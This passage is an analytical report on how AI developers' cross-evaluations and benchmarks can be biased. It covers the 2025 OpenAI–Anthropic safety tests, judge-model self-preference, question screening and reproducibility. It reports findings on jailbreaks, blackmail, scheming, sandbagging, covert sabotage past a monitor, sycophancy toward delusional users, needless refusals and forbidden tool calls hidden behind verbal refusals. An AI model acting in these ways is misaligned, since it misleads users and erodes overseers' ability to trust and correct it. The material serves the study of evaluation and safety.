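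The report is inconsistent about o4-mini. Its opening summary rates both o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as the Claude models, but its detailed findings group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including misuse. The detailed findings are probably the better guide to misuse, since they refer to particular tests.

Other results were less flattering to Anthropic. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The most worrying form, encouraging users who seemed delusional, was especially common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Opus 4 was also the most likely to report its fictional employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, though only by a modest margin.

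o3 had one clear weakness, which was refusing harmless requests in fields such as cybersecurity. The judge gave it high scores for needless refusal in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. If each model had about 1,250 conversations, that is roughly 50 cases for o3 and no more than 12 for Sonnet 4, too large a difference for chance to explain easily.

o3's lead over the Claude models didn't survive a change of auditor. In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had no list of situations to explore and simply looked for bad behaviour, in 50 investigations per model. OpenAI's models were again somewhat easier to misuse, but this time o3 was no better than the Claude models. If one company's two tests can disagree about whether o3 is safer than Claude, a disagreement between two companies' tests is weak evidence of bias.

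### How Anthropic's setup affected OpenAI's models

Anthropic had built its main harness for Claude. It put tool calls in the text of the conversation, marked with special tags, instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of all transcripts, typically by writing that they would use a tool and then ending their turn. Bowman and colleagues say the harness was "almost certainly" to blame. They don't think the problem changed the findings on misuse or sycophancy much, but it made the more complicated tests of deception hard to interpret, and they published no scores for those tests.

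Anthropic's software also discarded the models' private reasoning between turns, as ARC Prize's Standard harness does. This probably made OpenAI's models look safer on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must do an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one, without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded at the secret task much more often, so in absolute terms they looked more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to how well each model could use tools in their setup. After allowing for general competence, they found o3 less effective at sabotage than they had expected and o4-mini more effective.

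Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had the opposite problem, because its researchers had designed them around Claude's known faults. In these fictional situations, a model can blackmail someone or leak documents. GPT-4.1 behaved badly about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models. The researchers had to alter the scenarios for the two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, so their blackmail rates of 9% and 1% of runs can't be compared with the other models' rates.

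### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's first group of tests concerned the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a developer's instructions take priority over a user's. In one test, OpenAI put a password in the model's instructions and had simulated users try to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini.

The Claude models also beat o3 on conversations in which a user keeps pushing the model to break its instructions. OpenAI said this was to be expected, because people had written the conversations while looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and the test replayed the same words to every model. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

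The second group tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions rephrased in the past tense, as if about history. Claude scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that most of the difference came from errors by its automatic grader.

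The grader recognised blunt refusals but often wrongly failed answers that redirected the user to something harmless. For example, when a prejudiced landlord asked what to tell unwanted tenants, Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, while Opus 4 failed for listing lawful criteria for choosing tenants, to be applied equally to everyone. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

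OpenAI's scoring method may have magnified these errors, because its main measure covers only the most harmful tenth of the jailbreak attempts. Suppose there are 1,200 prompts, and the grader's own scores determine which 120 answers make up that tenth. If a model answers every prompt safely but the grader wrongly marks 24 answers (2%) as completely harmful, all 24 can end up among the 120. The model then scores 1 − 24/120, or 80%, although the grader graded 98% of the answers correctly.

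OpenAI found and reported grader errors that had lowered its competitor's scores, which counts against the idea that developers fix only the faults that hurt their own models. It found the errors by reading answers, which it discussed in the report, but it left the lower scores uncorrected. Anyone who copied those scores into a table would have copied the errors too.

In another jailbreak test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and guide students without giving away answers. o3 and o4-mini did very well. So did Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. To make the comparison fair to Claude, OpenAI left out an extra layer of developer instructions that its own models accept but Claude lacks, which put OpenAI's models at a slight disadvantage. With that layer, o3 scored above 98% and GPT-4.1 above 75%.

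### Refusing to answer and getting it wrong

The largest difference between the companies' models was in how they handled factual questions they might get wrong. OpenAI ran two tests in which the models had no internet access, one asking for details about real people and the other asking short factual questions. The Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in one test, so they gave few false answers but also few correct ones. On the questions about people, o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more false statements. GPT-4o did best on that test.

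On the short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 as for the two Claude models. Which of them did better therefore depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while a bold one answers 96 and gets 48 right. The table counts one point for each correct answer and nothing for a refusal:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Bold model |
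|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 48 |
| Half a point | 7.5 | 24 |
| One point | 0 | 0 |
| Two points | −15 | −48 |

The model that answers more often scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than one point, and the model that refuses more often scores higher if it is more. A developer could therefore choose the penalty that favours its own model without changing any answers. OpenAI says in its report that it prefers a refusal to a false answer, which favours Claude, but it also warns in the summary that so many refusals make the models less useful.

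Neither test shows how the models behave in ordinary use. With web browsing on, every model answers nearly all of these questions correctly. The short questions also come from a set whose creators made it difficult for ChatGPT in particular.

### Scheming

OpenAI's last group of tests looked for scheming, such as lying about an action or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI had designed 13 situations with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and ran each model 100 times in each situation. In one, an agent can get access to a powerful tool only by promising not to use it, and can then break the promise. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates of scheming. Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini had higher rates, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

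Small differences between these averages are weak evidence that the models differ, because each average depends on which 13 situations were tested. OpenAI reports that the rates varied strongly between situations. If their standard deviation were 25 points, the choice of situations would give each average a standard error of about 7 points (25/√13). Random variation between runs of the same situations would contribute a standard error of at most 1.4 points.

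OpenAI had also developed nearly all of these situations by looking for circumstances in which its own smaller reasoning models misbehaved. Claude did about the same as OpenAI's models, though we might expect such a test to favour Claude. Perhaps Claude would do worse than them on a neutral set of situations, or perhaps models from different companies have similar weaknesses.

### Where the two reports agree

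The reports covered the same six models with different tests, so the table compares conclusions, not scores:

| Model and behaviour | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, harmful requests | More willing to help than Claude | Easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models and Claude | Yes |
| o3, harmful requests | As cautious as Sonnet 4 in the main audit | About as resistant as Claude, after allowing for grader errors | Yes |
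| o4-mini, harmful requests | More willing to help than Claude | At least as resistant as Claude | No |
| o3, refusals | Most needless refusals, about 4% | Seldom declines a factual question | Opposite impressions |
| Sonnet 4, refusals | Needless refusals in under 1% of transcripts | Declines many factual questions | Opposite impressions |
| Opus 4 compared with Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 helps more with misuse | Opus 4 schemes more when reasoning | Sonnet 4 does better in both |

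The finding on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is the most secure, because OpenAI got the same result in its own tests, even though that result went against its commercial interest. The favourable view of o3 is also fairly secure, because Anthropic had no reason to favour the model and OpenAI says it found much the same in its own earlier tests.

The companies' findings on refusals mostly don't conflict, because they measured different things. Anthropic counted refusals of harmless tasks that sounded dangerous, and OpenAI counted cases in which a model wouldn't state a fact, so a model can easily score low on one measure and high on the other. Still, in each company's test the competitor's models refused more often than the company's own, so anyone who read only one report would have concluded that the competitor's models were the overcautious ones.

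o4-mini may have done worse in Anthropic's test than in OpenAI's because it resists disguised questions better than sustained pressure. Anthropic's auditor pressed models over dozens of turns, often with a system prompt that encouraged them to comply, while OpenAI's main test used disguised questions. Anthropic's judge, a Claude model, could also have lowered o4-mini's score.

### Why the exercise can't measure an own-model effect

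Calculating the own-model effect requires both companies' scores for both companies' models on the same test. In 2025 each company ran only its own tests, so any difference between the reports could come from the tests measuring different things.

Suppose o3 is 3 points safer than Opus 4 on the behaviours Anthropic tests, and 3 points less safe on those OpenAI tests. If both companies test honestly, Anthropic will report that o3 is ahead and OpenAI will report that Opus 4 is ahead, so each will seem to favour the other's model. If each company instead adds 3 points to its own model's score, both will report a tie and appear impartial.

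This example is plausible because developers write many of their safety tests to expose weaknesses in their own models. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios and several of OpenAI's tests began that way. A developer's familiarity with its own model helps the model on tests of usefulness but can hurt it on safety tests, because the developer knows where to look for problems.

Both companies said they weren't aiming for precise comparisons, because each had better access to its own models and more experience with them. This seems right, so the lack of obvious favouritism in the two reports is weak evidence either way. The results are still very different from those of the sponsored drug trials, in which nine out of ten abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug.

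Favouritism could also affect how a company describes its results. OpenAI repeatedly mentions in its account that GPT-5, which it had since launched, does better on the problems Anthropic found. Anthropic likewise points to progress in Claude Opus 4.1. Each company based its claim on its own tests of its own new model, though both claims may be true.

### How a judge model can favour its own family

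In Anthropic's exercise, Claude Opus 4 graded conversations by Claude Opus 4. The judge wasn't shown which model it was grading, except in the rare cases where the model named itself. Apart from those cases, the judge couldn't favour a model because of its name, but a judge can favour output from its own model family even when that output is unlabelled.

A model used as a judge might recognise its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models grade summaries of news articles. (Bowman is also the first author of Anthropic's 2025 report.) With a simple prompt, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries. Both reached over 90% accuracy, and the better a model recognised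 its own summaries, the more it favoured them. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, though the training may also have changed the models in other ways.

A model acting as judge doesn't need to consciously recognise its own answers to favour them, either. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and usually a high one to its own phrasing. If the judge rates more probable text as better, it will favour its own answers and similar ones.

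In a safety test, a judge's standards can matter more than whether it recognises a model's writing style. Anthropic trained Claude according to its own view of which requests are harmful and how to decline them. A Claude judge will probably apply the same view and so tend to approve of a Claude model's choices. OpenAI's jailbreak grader made a related error by passing blunt refusals and failing tactful ones. These mistakes hurt Claude more, whether or not the grader recognised any model's writing.

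### When a judge is right to prefer its own answer

A judge model that prefers its own family's answers may be correct, because the best judges are often the best models. If a judge picks its own answer in 60 of 100 comparisons and careful human graders pick it in only 50, the extra 10 picks are self-preference. There would be no self-preference to correct for if the graders also picked it 60 times.

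In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected expert human ratings for more than 5,000 answers and had nine judge models rate the same answers. They then tested statistically whether each judge rated its own answers higher than their quality warranted, after allowing for how highly that judge rated answers in general. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers and those of other models from the same company, but not every judge did.

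Justified self-preference is easier to separate from bias in mathematics and programming, where an answer is either right or wrong. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used such tasks and found that much of strong models' self-preference was justified because their answers were better. The preference was unjustified when the judge had itself got the question wrong. Strong models made fewer such mistakes, but were more likely to favour their own answer when it was wrong. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

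A judge model's self-preference can extend to models made by other companies. Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a judge tends to favour models trained on its output or on that of a related model. Choosing a judge from a company with no model in the comparison may therefore not remove the bias, because one of the models being compared may have been trained on text from that judge or a related model.

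These experiments mostly used short answers. Anthropic's transcripts ran to dozens of turns, which gives a judge much more text to recognise a style from. But its judge was checking for particular kinds of harm, which may depend less on taste than choosing the better of two summaries. The size of any self-preference in the 2025 exercise is unknown.

The judge gave higher scores for worse behaviour, so self-preference would have made OpenAI's models look worse than they were. The finding that o3 was as well aligned as Claude, or better, is more credible because it went against this bias. The finding on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was in the direction of the bias, but OpenAI's tests support it, and a judge has little room for interpretation when a model gives a detailed bomb recipe. Self-preference might, however, explain the poor result for o4-mini.

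### Remedies for self-preference

Anthropic could have measured much of this bias by having an OpenAI model grade the same transcripts. Suppose that on a ten-point scale of harm, a Claude judge gives Opus 4 a score of 4 and GPT-4.1 a score of 6, while an OpenAI judge gives them 4.5 and 5.5. The gap between the models is 2 points with the Claude judge and 1 point with the OpenAI judge, so the judges favour their own developer's model by an average of half a point. The harness and the choice of questions can't explain this difference, because both judges graded the same transcripts. Only human graders could then show which judge was more accurate.

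Evaluators can also average the scores from several companies' judges. If judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each give their own company's models 6 extra points on a 100-point scale, averaging the three judges' scores reduces each company's bonus to 2 points. The bonuses cancel when those companies' models are compared with each other, but a model from Mistral, which has no judge on the panel, is still at a 2-point disadvantage.

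Another option is to exclude each judge from grading models from its own family. But if one judge is stricter than another, different models will face different standards. The evaluator would have to correct for that by having every judge grade some of the same answers.

Hiding the models' names from the judge is easy and worth doing, but the judge can still be influenced by the style of an answer. For factual questions, an evaluator could reduce that influence by having a third model rewrite every answer in a uniform style before the judge reads it. This wouldn't suit a safety test, in which the judge may need to assess the exact wording of a refusal or a lie.

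The simplest remedy is to use questions with definite answers wherever possible, so that judges have little discretion. Google did this in one of its own benchmarks.

### A Google benchmark with an OpenAI model in first place

Kelly (2026) announced the benchmark Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026, in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. It has 544 easy questions, many of them about pictures, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the main measure is how consistently a model gets all four right over repeated attempts.

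The accompanying paper, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but scored only 80.5% to 92.4% on the stricter measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the model with 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google wrote the questions, chose the scoring rule, ran the models and published a ranking with a competitor's model, Astra, at the top. Developers' tests therefore don't always put their own models first, though this is only one result. The top five models averaged 85.8%, and the four behind Astra averaged about 84.2%, some 8 points below it. Google's setup could have given its own models a few extra points, and Astra might well have come first anyway.

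Google's method of choosing questions may also have worked against its own models. Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. This kind of screening favours questions that the models used for screening tend to get wrong.

This effect can be large. Suppose five panel models each fail 5% of the candidate questions, independently of one another. The share that at least one model fails is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, and only these questions enter the benchmark. Each panel model therefore fails 0.05/0.226, or about 22%, of the benchmark questions. An equally good model from outside the panel, with unrelated weaknesses, would still fail only 5% of the benchmark.

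With these numbers, at least one Google model failed 43% of the surviving questions, while OpenAI's model failed 22%. The real imbalance could be larger, because one of Google's two models was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that probably failed more often than the rest. Not all the models in the final ranking were on the panel, but a new model often shares some of its predecessor's weaknesses. A Google model could therefore rank lower on this benchmark partly because Google screened the questions with more of its own models than OpenAI's.

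Google may have written a test that was hard for its own models because it knew and used them, as may also have happened with the safety tests of 2025. There is no sign that Google intended this. Its researchers wanted questions that strong models still got wrong, and a company has its own models at hand.

### The cross-testing agreement of 2026

The Information first reported on 21 September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, that the two companies had come close to repeating their exercise under a binding contract. According to SBS News' Korean account of that report, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the companies and their lawyers had worked on the agreement early in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's models to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The Taiwanese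 outlet 聯合新聞網 added in *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* that the agreement excluded unreleased models.

Accounts differ on what became of the deal. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as still under way in September. SBS News reported that a person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, makes a third-hand claim, quoting a podcast's summary of the coverage, that the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Both companies declined to comment. It is clear only that they negotiated and that neither has confirmed signing anything.

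Ehsan suggests that such a deal might fail because a competitor could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, or because a competitor's written warning could be used in court against a company that released its model anyway. Elon Musk, who had proposed that laboratories test each other's models before release, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". The worry about imitation is less convincing for models already on sale, since anyone can buy access to them, but a written warning from any outside evaluator could raise the same liability problem.

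Competition law is another obstacle. SBS News reports that Dario Amodei has worried that cooperation between leading AI companies could break antitrust rules. On 20 September, a group of paying customers filed an antitrust suit over the companies' public support for slowing AI development.

The reported terms covered access and data. Unless the companies had also agreed to run some of the same tests, a second exercise, like the first, couldn't have shown whether either company was evaluating its own models leniently. It might still have found dangerous faults, which was its purpose.

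A separate plan could bring in a third developer. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to set up a safety standards body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

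## How a reported result can be checked by someone else

Competitors seldom test each other's models, so third parties do most of the checking. They need at least a record of how the developer produced the score. If the record is good enough, they can rerun the test. A neutral operator can also run it on every company's models under one protocol. These checks don't stop a developer from publishing only its best results. Preventing that requires rules that apply before testing starts.

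### What a complete record contains

Outsiders can repeat a test only if they know everything that affected the score. The table lists what a developer should publish, with a case in which each item mattered:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | Meta entered a different Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena from the one it released |
| Host and interface | GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond with its best host and below 40% with its worst |
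| Harness and version | Codex added 15 points to the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro |
| Settings and budget | With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort and 62.7% at max |
| Number of runs | The best of ten equally good runs overstates performance by about 1.5 standard deviations |
| Excluded questions | OpenAI tested o3 on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified |
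| Grading code | Two rules for reading identical answers gave FLARE accuracies up to 42 points apart |
| Raw outputs | OpenAI found its jailbreak grader's errors by reading Claude's answers |

Developers seldom publish all this, and when Reuel and colleagues checked developers' records, they found none of the basic settings. Testing software often hides failures too. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular programs for testing and training models, and none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped such runs without showing a count, and 11 included serious failures in the score. The 50 programs weren't a random sample, but they include the standard software for many well-known benchmarks.

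Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies in how software reports results: 22 concern success rates, 9 costs or token counts, and 6 running times. The list mixes strong and weak evidence. Only five discrepancies come from treating the same output, submission or request differently. Others come from comparing separate runs of a model, or two measures that share a name but are defined differently.

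One of the five concerns GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. One group had run the model with a harness called SWE-agent, and another had used Agentless, the harness OpenAI chose for o1. SWE-agent produced no repair for 50 of the 500 problems, and Agentless produced none for 4. The gap between the two scores is 15.6 points if missing repairs count as failures and 13.3 points if they don't count at all. Totals of 116 and 194 solved problems would fit both gaps:

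| Rule | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing repairs count as failures | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Missing repairs don't count | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 |

The reporting rule therefore explains only 2.3 points, and most of the gap must come from the harnesses. The first rule seems better for a customer, since a tool that returns nothing hasn't fixed the fault. Nobody could have done this calculation if the two groups had published only their scores.

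Programs that score the same benchmark can also handle faults such as timeouts differently. Suppose the tests time out on 20 of the 500 problems, and the model solved 350 of the other 480. SWE-bench's official program counts timeouts as failures, which gives a score of 70.0%. SWE-agent leaves those problems out, which gives 72.9%. A third program, verifiers, tries again and may get results for some of the 20.

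The scoring method affects results more on some tests than on others. When Masters and colleagues regraded stored results from tau-bench, the choice of grader changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA, different rules for extracting answers changed scores by only 1 point.

Someone with the stored outputs can also answer questions that the original evaluators didn't ask. In a safety test called GAP, Masters and colleagues found that agents made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 (20.6%) of the 4,855 cases where their written answer counted as safe, usually while refusing the request in words. A developer that published only the rate of safe answers would have made its model look much safer than it was.

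One proposal is for evaluators to publish a "rollout card" with each result. The card contains the full record of every run, including crashes, along with the rule used to produce each score and a list of what that rule left out. An evaluator who has to withhold something, such as the details of a working cyberattack, states on the card what is missing and why.

A card is useful for testing whether results differ because of how evaluators run the tests, since a reader can apply one evaluator's rule to the other's outputs and see whether the gap closes. It is less useful for detecting favouritism. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that cards don't prevent selective reporting, and a developer could publish a flawless card for the best of ten runs. A card also can't prove which checkpoint produced the outputs.

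### How closely a rerun should match

Rerunning an evaluation with the developer's own setup can show that the reported score doesn't reproduce. The checker should decide beforehand how large a gap will count as a disagreement. Otherwise, a checker with a stake in the result could dismiss a 3-point gap as noise for one developer and call it a failure to reproduce for another.

The tolerance depends on how much scores vary between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, and the developer averages m runs while the checker averages n, two honest results from the same setup will differ by less than

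1.96 σ √(1/m + 1/n)

about 95% of the time. With the 1.4 points from the earlier GPQA Diamond example, this gives:

| Developer's runs | Checker's runs | Tolerance in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 16 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.0 |

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, but if the developer ran the test only once, the tolerance will stay above 2.7 points however many times a checker repeats it. If the developer doesn't disclose the number of runs, a checker can't calculate the tolerance.

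As in the earlier comparisons, the calculation must leave out the error from the choice of questions. In the GPQA Diamond example, including it would widen the tolerance for the difference between two eight-run averages from 1.4 points to about 6, so a score that was 4 points too high would usually pass. NIST's *New Report* announces a publication on statistical problems of this kind. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on such questions in general, and warns that evaluators often calculate confidence intervals with a method that doesn't fit the quantity they report.

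A launch announcement may quote 20 benchmarks. If a checker applies a 95% tolerance to each score and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one honestly reported score will fail the check. To reduce that chance to 5%, the checker would have to widen every tolerance by about half, which means going from 1.4 points to 2.1 when comparing two averages of eight runs each.

Passing a check is only weak evidence that a score is fair. A score that is really 1 point too high would still fall within the 1.4-point tolerance about 70% of the time. Checkers should therefore publish the size and direction of every gap. Twenty gaps of about a point in the developer's favour would be strong evidence of a consistent difference in that direction, even if each score passed.

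These tolerances apply only if the checker uses the developer's setup. A checker who has to guess the harness would need to allow another 10 points or more on an agent test, and many of the disputed gaps would then fall within the tolerance. If a gap remains with the developer's setup, the developer may have published a lucky run, made a mistake or tested a different model.

### When the model has changed

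Anyone can keep a copy of an open model's weights. The developer of a closed model may update or withdraw the checkpoint after publishing its score, and outsiders may not find out.

A checker who ran the test at launch can detect a later change to the model by running it again. Suppose the developer reported 85%, and the checker got 84% at launch but 79% six months later with the same setup. The model on sale has probably changed, so the 6-point gap between the developer's score and the later run is not evidence that the developer inflated its score. Without the launch run, the checker could not tell which of the two explained the gap.

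Once a checkpoint is gone, outsiders can still regrade its stored outputs and check the arithmetic, but they can't confirm that the model produced those outputs. It would be fair to say that the score can no longer be checked, which doesn't mean that it failed a check. Developers could avoid the problem by keeping dated checkpoints available to evaluators for a fixed period, perhaps two years.

Results from models that never go on sale are even harder to check. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that research models broke into other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but says nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

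### One protocol for every company

A neutral operator can run the same tests on every company's models, so the developers don't choose the setup or which run to report. This therefore tests for favouritism more directly than rerunning one developer's result.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the company's index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted fields. For each test, the company publishes the number of questions and runs, the grading method and the weight. It also publishes prompts, rules for extracting answers and a history of changes to the method.

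Readers can check some of the arithmetic. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. These average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. He says small differences arise from rounding and because the company that calculates the total freezes one of the ratings it uses.

Checking the scores themselves is harder, because five of the nine tests are private and carry 60% of the weight. Artificial Analysis also runs four of the tests only once per model. This hardly matters for AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions, but it matters more for AA-Briefcase, which has only 91 tasks and accounts for 15% of the index.

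The index also changes over time. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 dropped three benchmarks that developers had long quoted in their marketing. Replacing tests is sensible when the best models all score near the top, but it makes an index score useful only with its version number.

A more ambitious proposal would have outside bodies run every benchmark that a developer quotes at a model's release. The developer would name the tests it wanted and give these bodies access to the checkpoint at least a week before launch. They would publish the results on launch day. Several companies, governments and donors would share the cost, so that no evaluator depended on a single funder. The developer could no longer publish only the best of several runs, though it could still leave out tests on which it expected to do badly.

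The American government has started something similar on a small scale. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, in July 2026 NIST announced AITE, a programme that scores models on data their developers can't see. It begins with models that handle images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so it doesn't yet cover most of the benchmarks developers report when they launch a model.

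The main objection to a common protocol is that a single harness may understate some models' abilities. To address this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says grading should always be the same for all models, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. Evaluators who adjust a protocol as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

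An operator can also report two results, one with a standard setup and one with a setup the developer chooses, as ARC Prize plans to do for ARC-AGI-3. This would answer most of the objection and help explain disputed gaps. Suppose the operator gets 60% with its standard setup and 68% with the developer's, and the developer has published 71%. The developer's setup accounts for 8 points of the 11-point gap. The other 3 must come from chance, selection or an undisclosed difference. But someone has to pay for twice as much testing, and a small company may not have a specialised setup to submit.

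### Registration and revision logs

Evaluators can limit selective reporting by publicly registering their protocol and list of tests before they start. If a developer registered 40 benchmarks and published results for 25, readers would know to ask about the other 15. If it registered ten configurations and published only the best score, readers could estimate how much luck had raised that score.

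A developer has sole access to its model for months, so it could run every test privately and then register only those on which the model did well. Registration would therefore restrain outside evaluators more than developers, unless developers had to register their tests before training ended or use questions they had never seen.

Registering a plan in advance could improve safety research, where outside evaluators may gain from alarming results. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a UK AISI report that criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. When Anthropic published its finding that Claude would resort to blackmail, most news coverage didn't emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce this behaviour and tried repeatedly. The researchers argue that extreme examples help to identify real dangers,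 which is reasonable, but a registered plan would have shown readers how many scenarios they tried and what they expected to find.

A revision log serves the same purpose after publication. Forlini could follow OpenAI's edits to the Astra announcement only through archived copies. A log would show the change in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back as two dated entries, each with the old figure, the new one and a reason. The rollout card format includes a log like this for changes to a run's record, and anyone who reverses a change must add a new entry instead of deleting the old one.

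Developers could also publish a hash of their results file at launch. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Anyone could then detect a later edit that the developer hadn't logged, but they couldn't tell from the hash whether the original figures were right.

### Public and private tests

Hidden questions protect against a developer training its model on the test. No record or log can reveal this kind of selection, and a rerun can't expose memorised answers. Gasser et al. (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that the same competitive pressures shape AI models and the tests used to verify them, so developers and their models learn to do well on whatever evaluators measure.

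Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a sign of memorisation in GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones. The samples are tiny and the recent problems may have been harder, but they would have to be much harder for difficulty alone to explain the result.

Private tests reduce this risk, but readers have to trust that the owner's interests haven't affected the result. Truong and colleagues warn that an owner who also sells access or consulting could shape a test to favour paying clients, for example by choosing tasks that suit their models, and nobody outside would see the choice. A developer can also have an advantage if it funded the test, as OpenAI funded FrontierMath.

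Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions, answers and scoring thresholds private while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, America's main college entrance exam, and NIST's tests of face recognition software work roughly this way. NIST runs every company's software on the same hidden data.

Private test questions are hard to keep from a model's developer, because the evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers. The developer could store the questions and train its next model on them. ARC Prize refused to test Claude Fable 5 for a similar reason. Each use of a private test removes some of its protection, unless the developer promises not to keep the questions or the evaluator runs the model on its own machines.

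The owner of a private test can release a public set of similar questions and compare scores on the two. For example, model A might score 85% on the public set and 75% on the private one, while model B scores 80% and 78%. If B's 2-point drop reflects the private set's greater difficulty, the other 8 points of A's drop may come from training on the public questions. But with 200 questions in each set, the standard error of that 8-point difference could be as high as 5.7 points. Halving it would take about 800 questions in each set.

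Outsiders also need a way to check the owner of a private test. A second organisation without commercial ties to either side could run the test under a confidentiality agreement and confirm the scores. The owner could also publish old questions when it retires them, along with the models' answers and grades. Even late publication lets outsiders discover a slanted test, and an owner who expects this has a reason to be careful.

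### What current rules require

Most guidance on evaluation records is voluntary. NIST released draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers choosing and running benchmarks and analysing and reporting the results. It is meant for both developers and outside evaluators. The international guidance on automated evaluation builds on this draft.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be demonstrably reproducible, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They must also have internal validity, meaning the test measured what it was supposed to under the test conditions, and external validity, meaning the result holds outside those conditions. These requirements apply to safety evaluations under the code, so they wouldn't necessarily cover a coding score in a launch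 announcement. A developer could also satisfy a regulator privately without publishing enough information for others to repeat the test.

News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. An audit law would need to cover evaluation results and the records behind them to make benchmark scores checkable. Otherwise, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without rerunning any tests.

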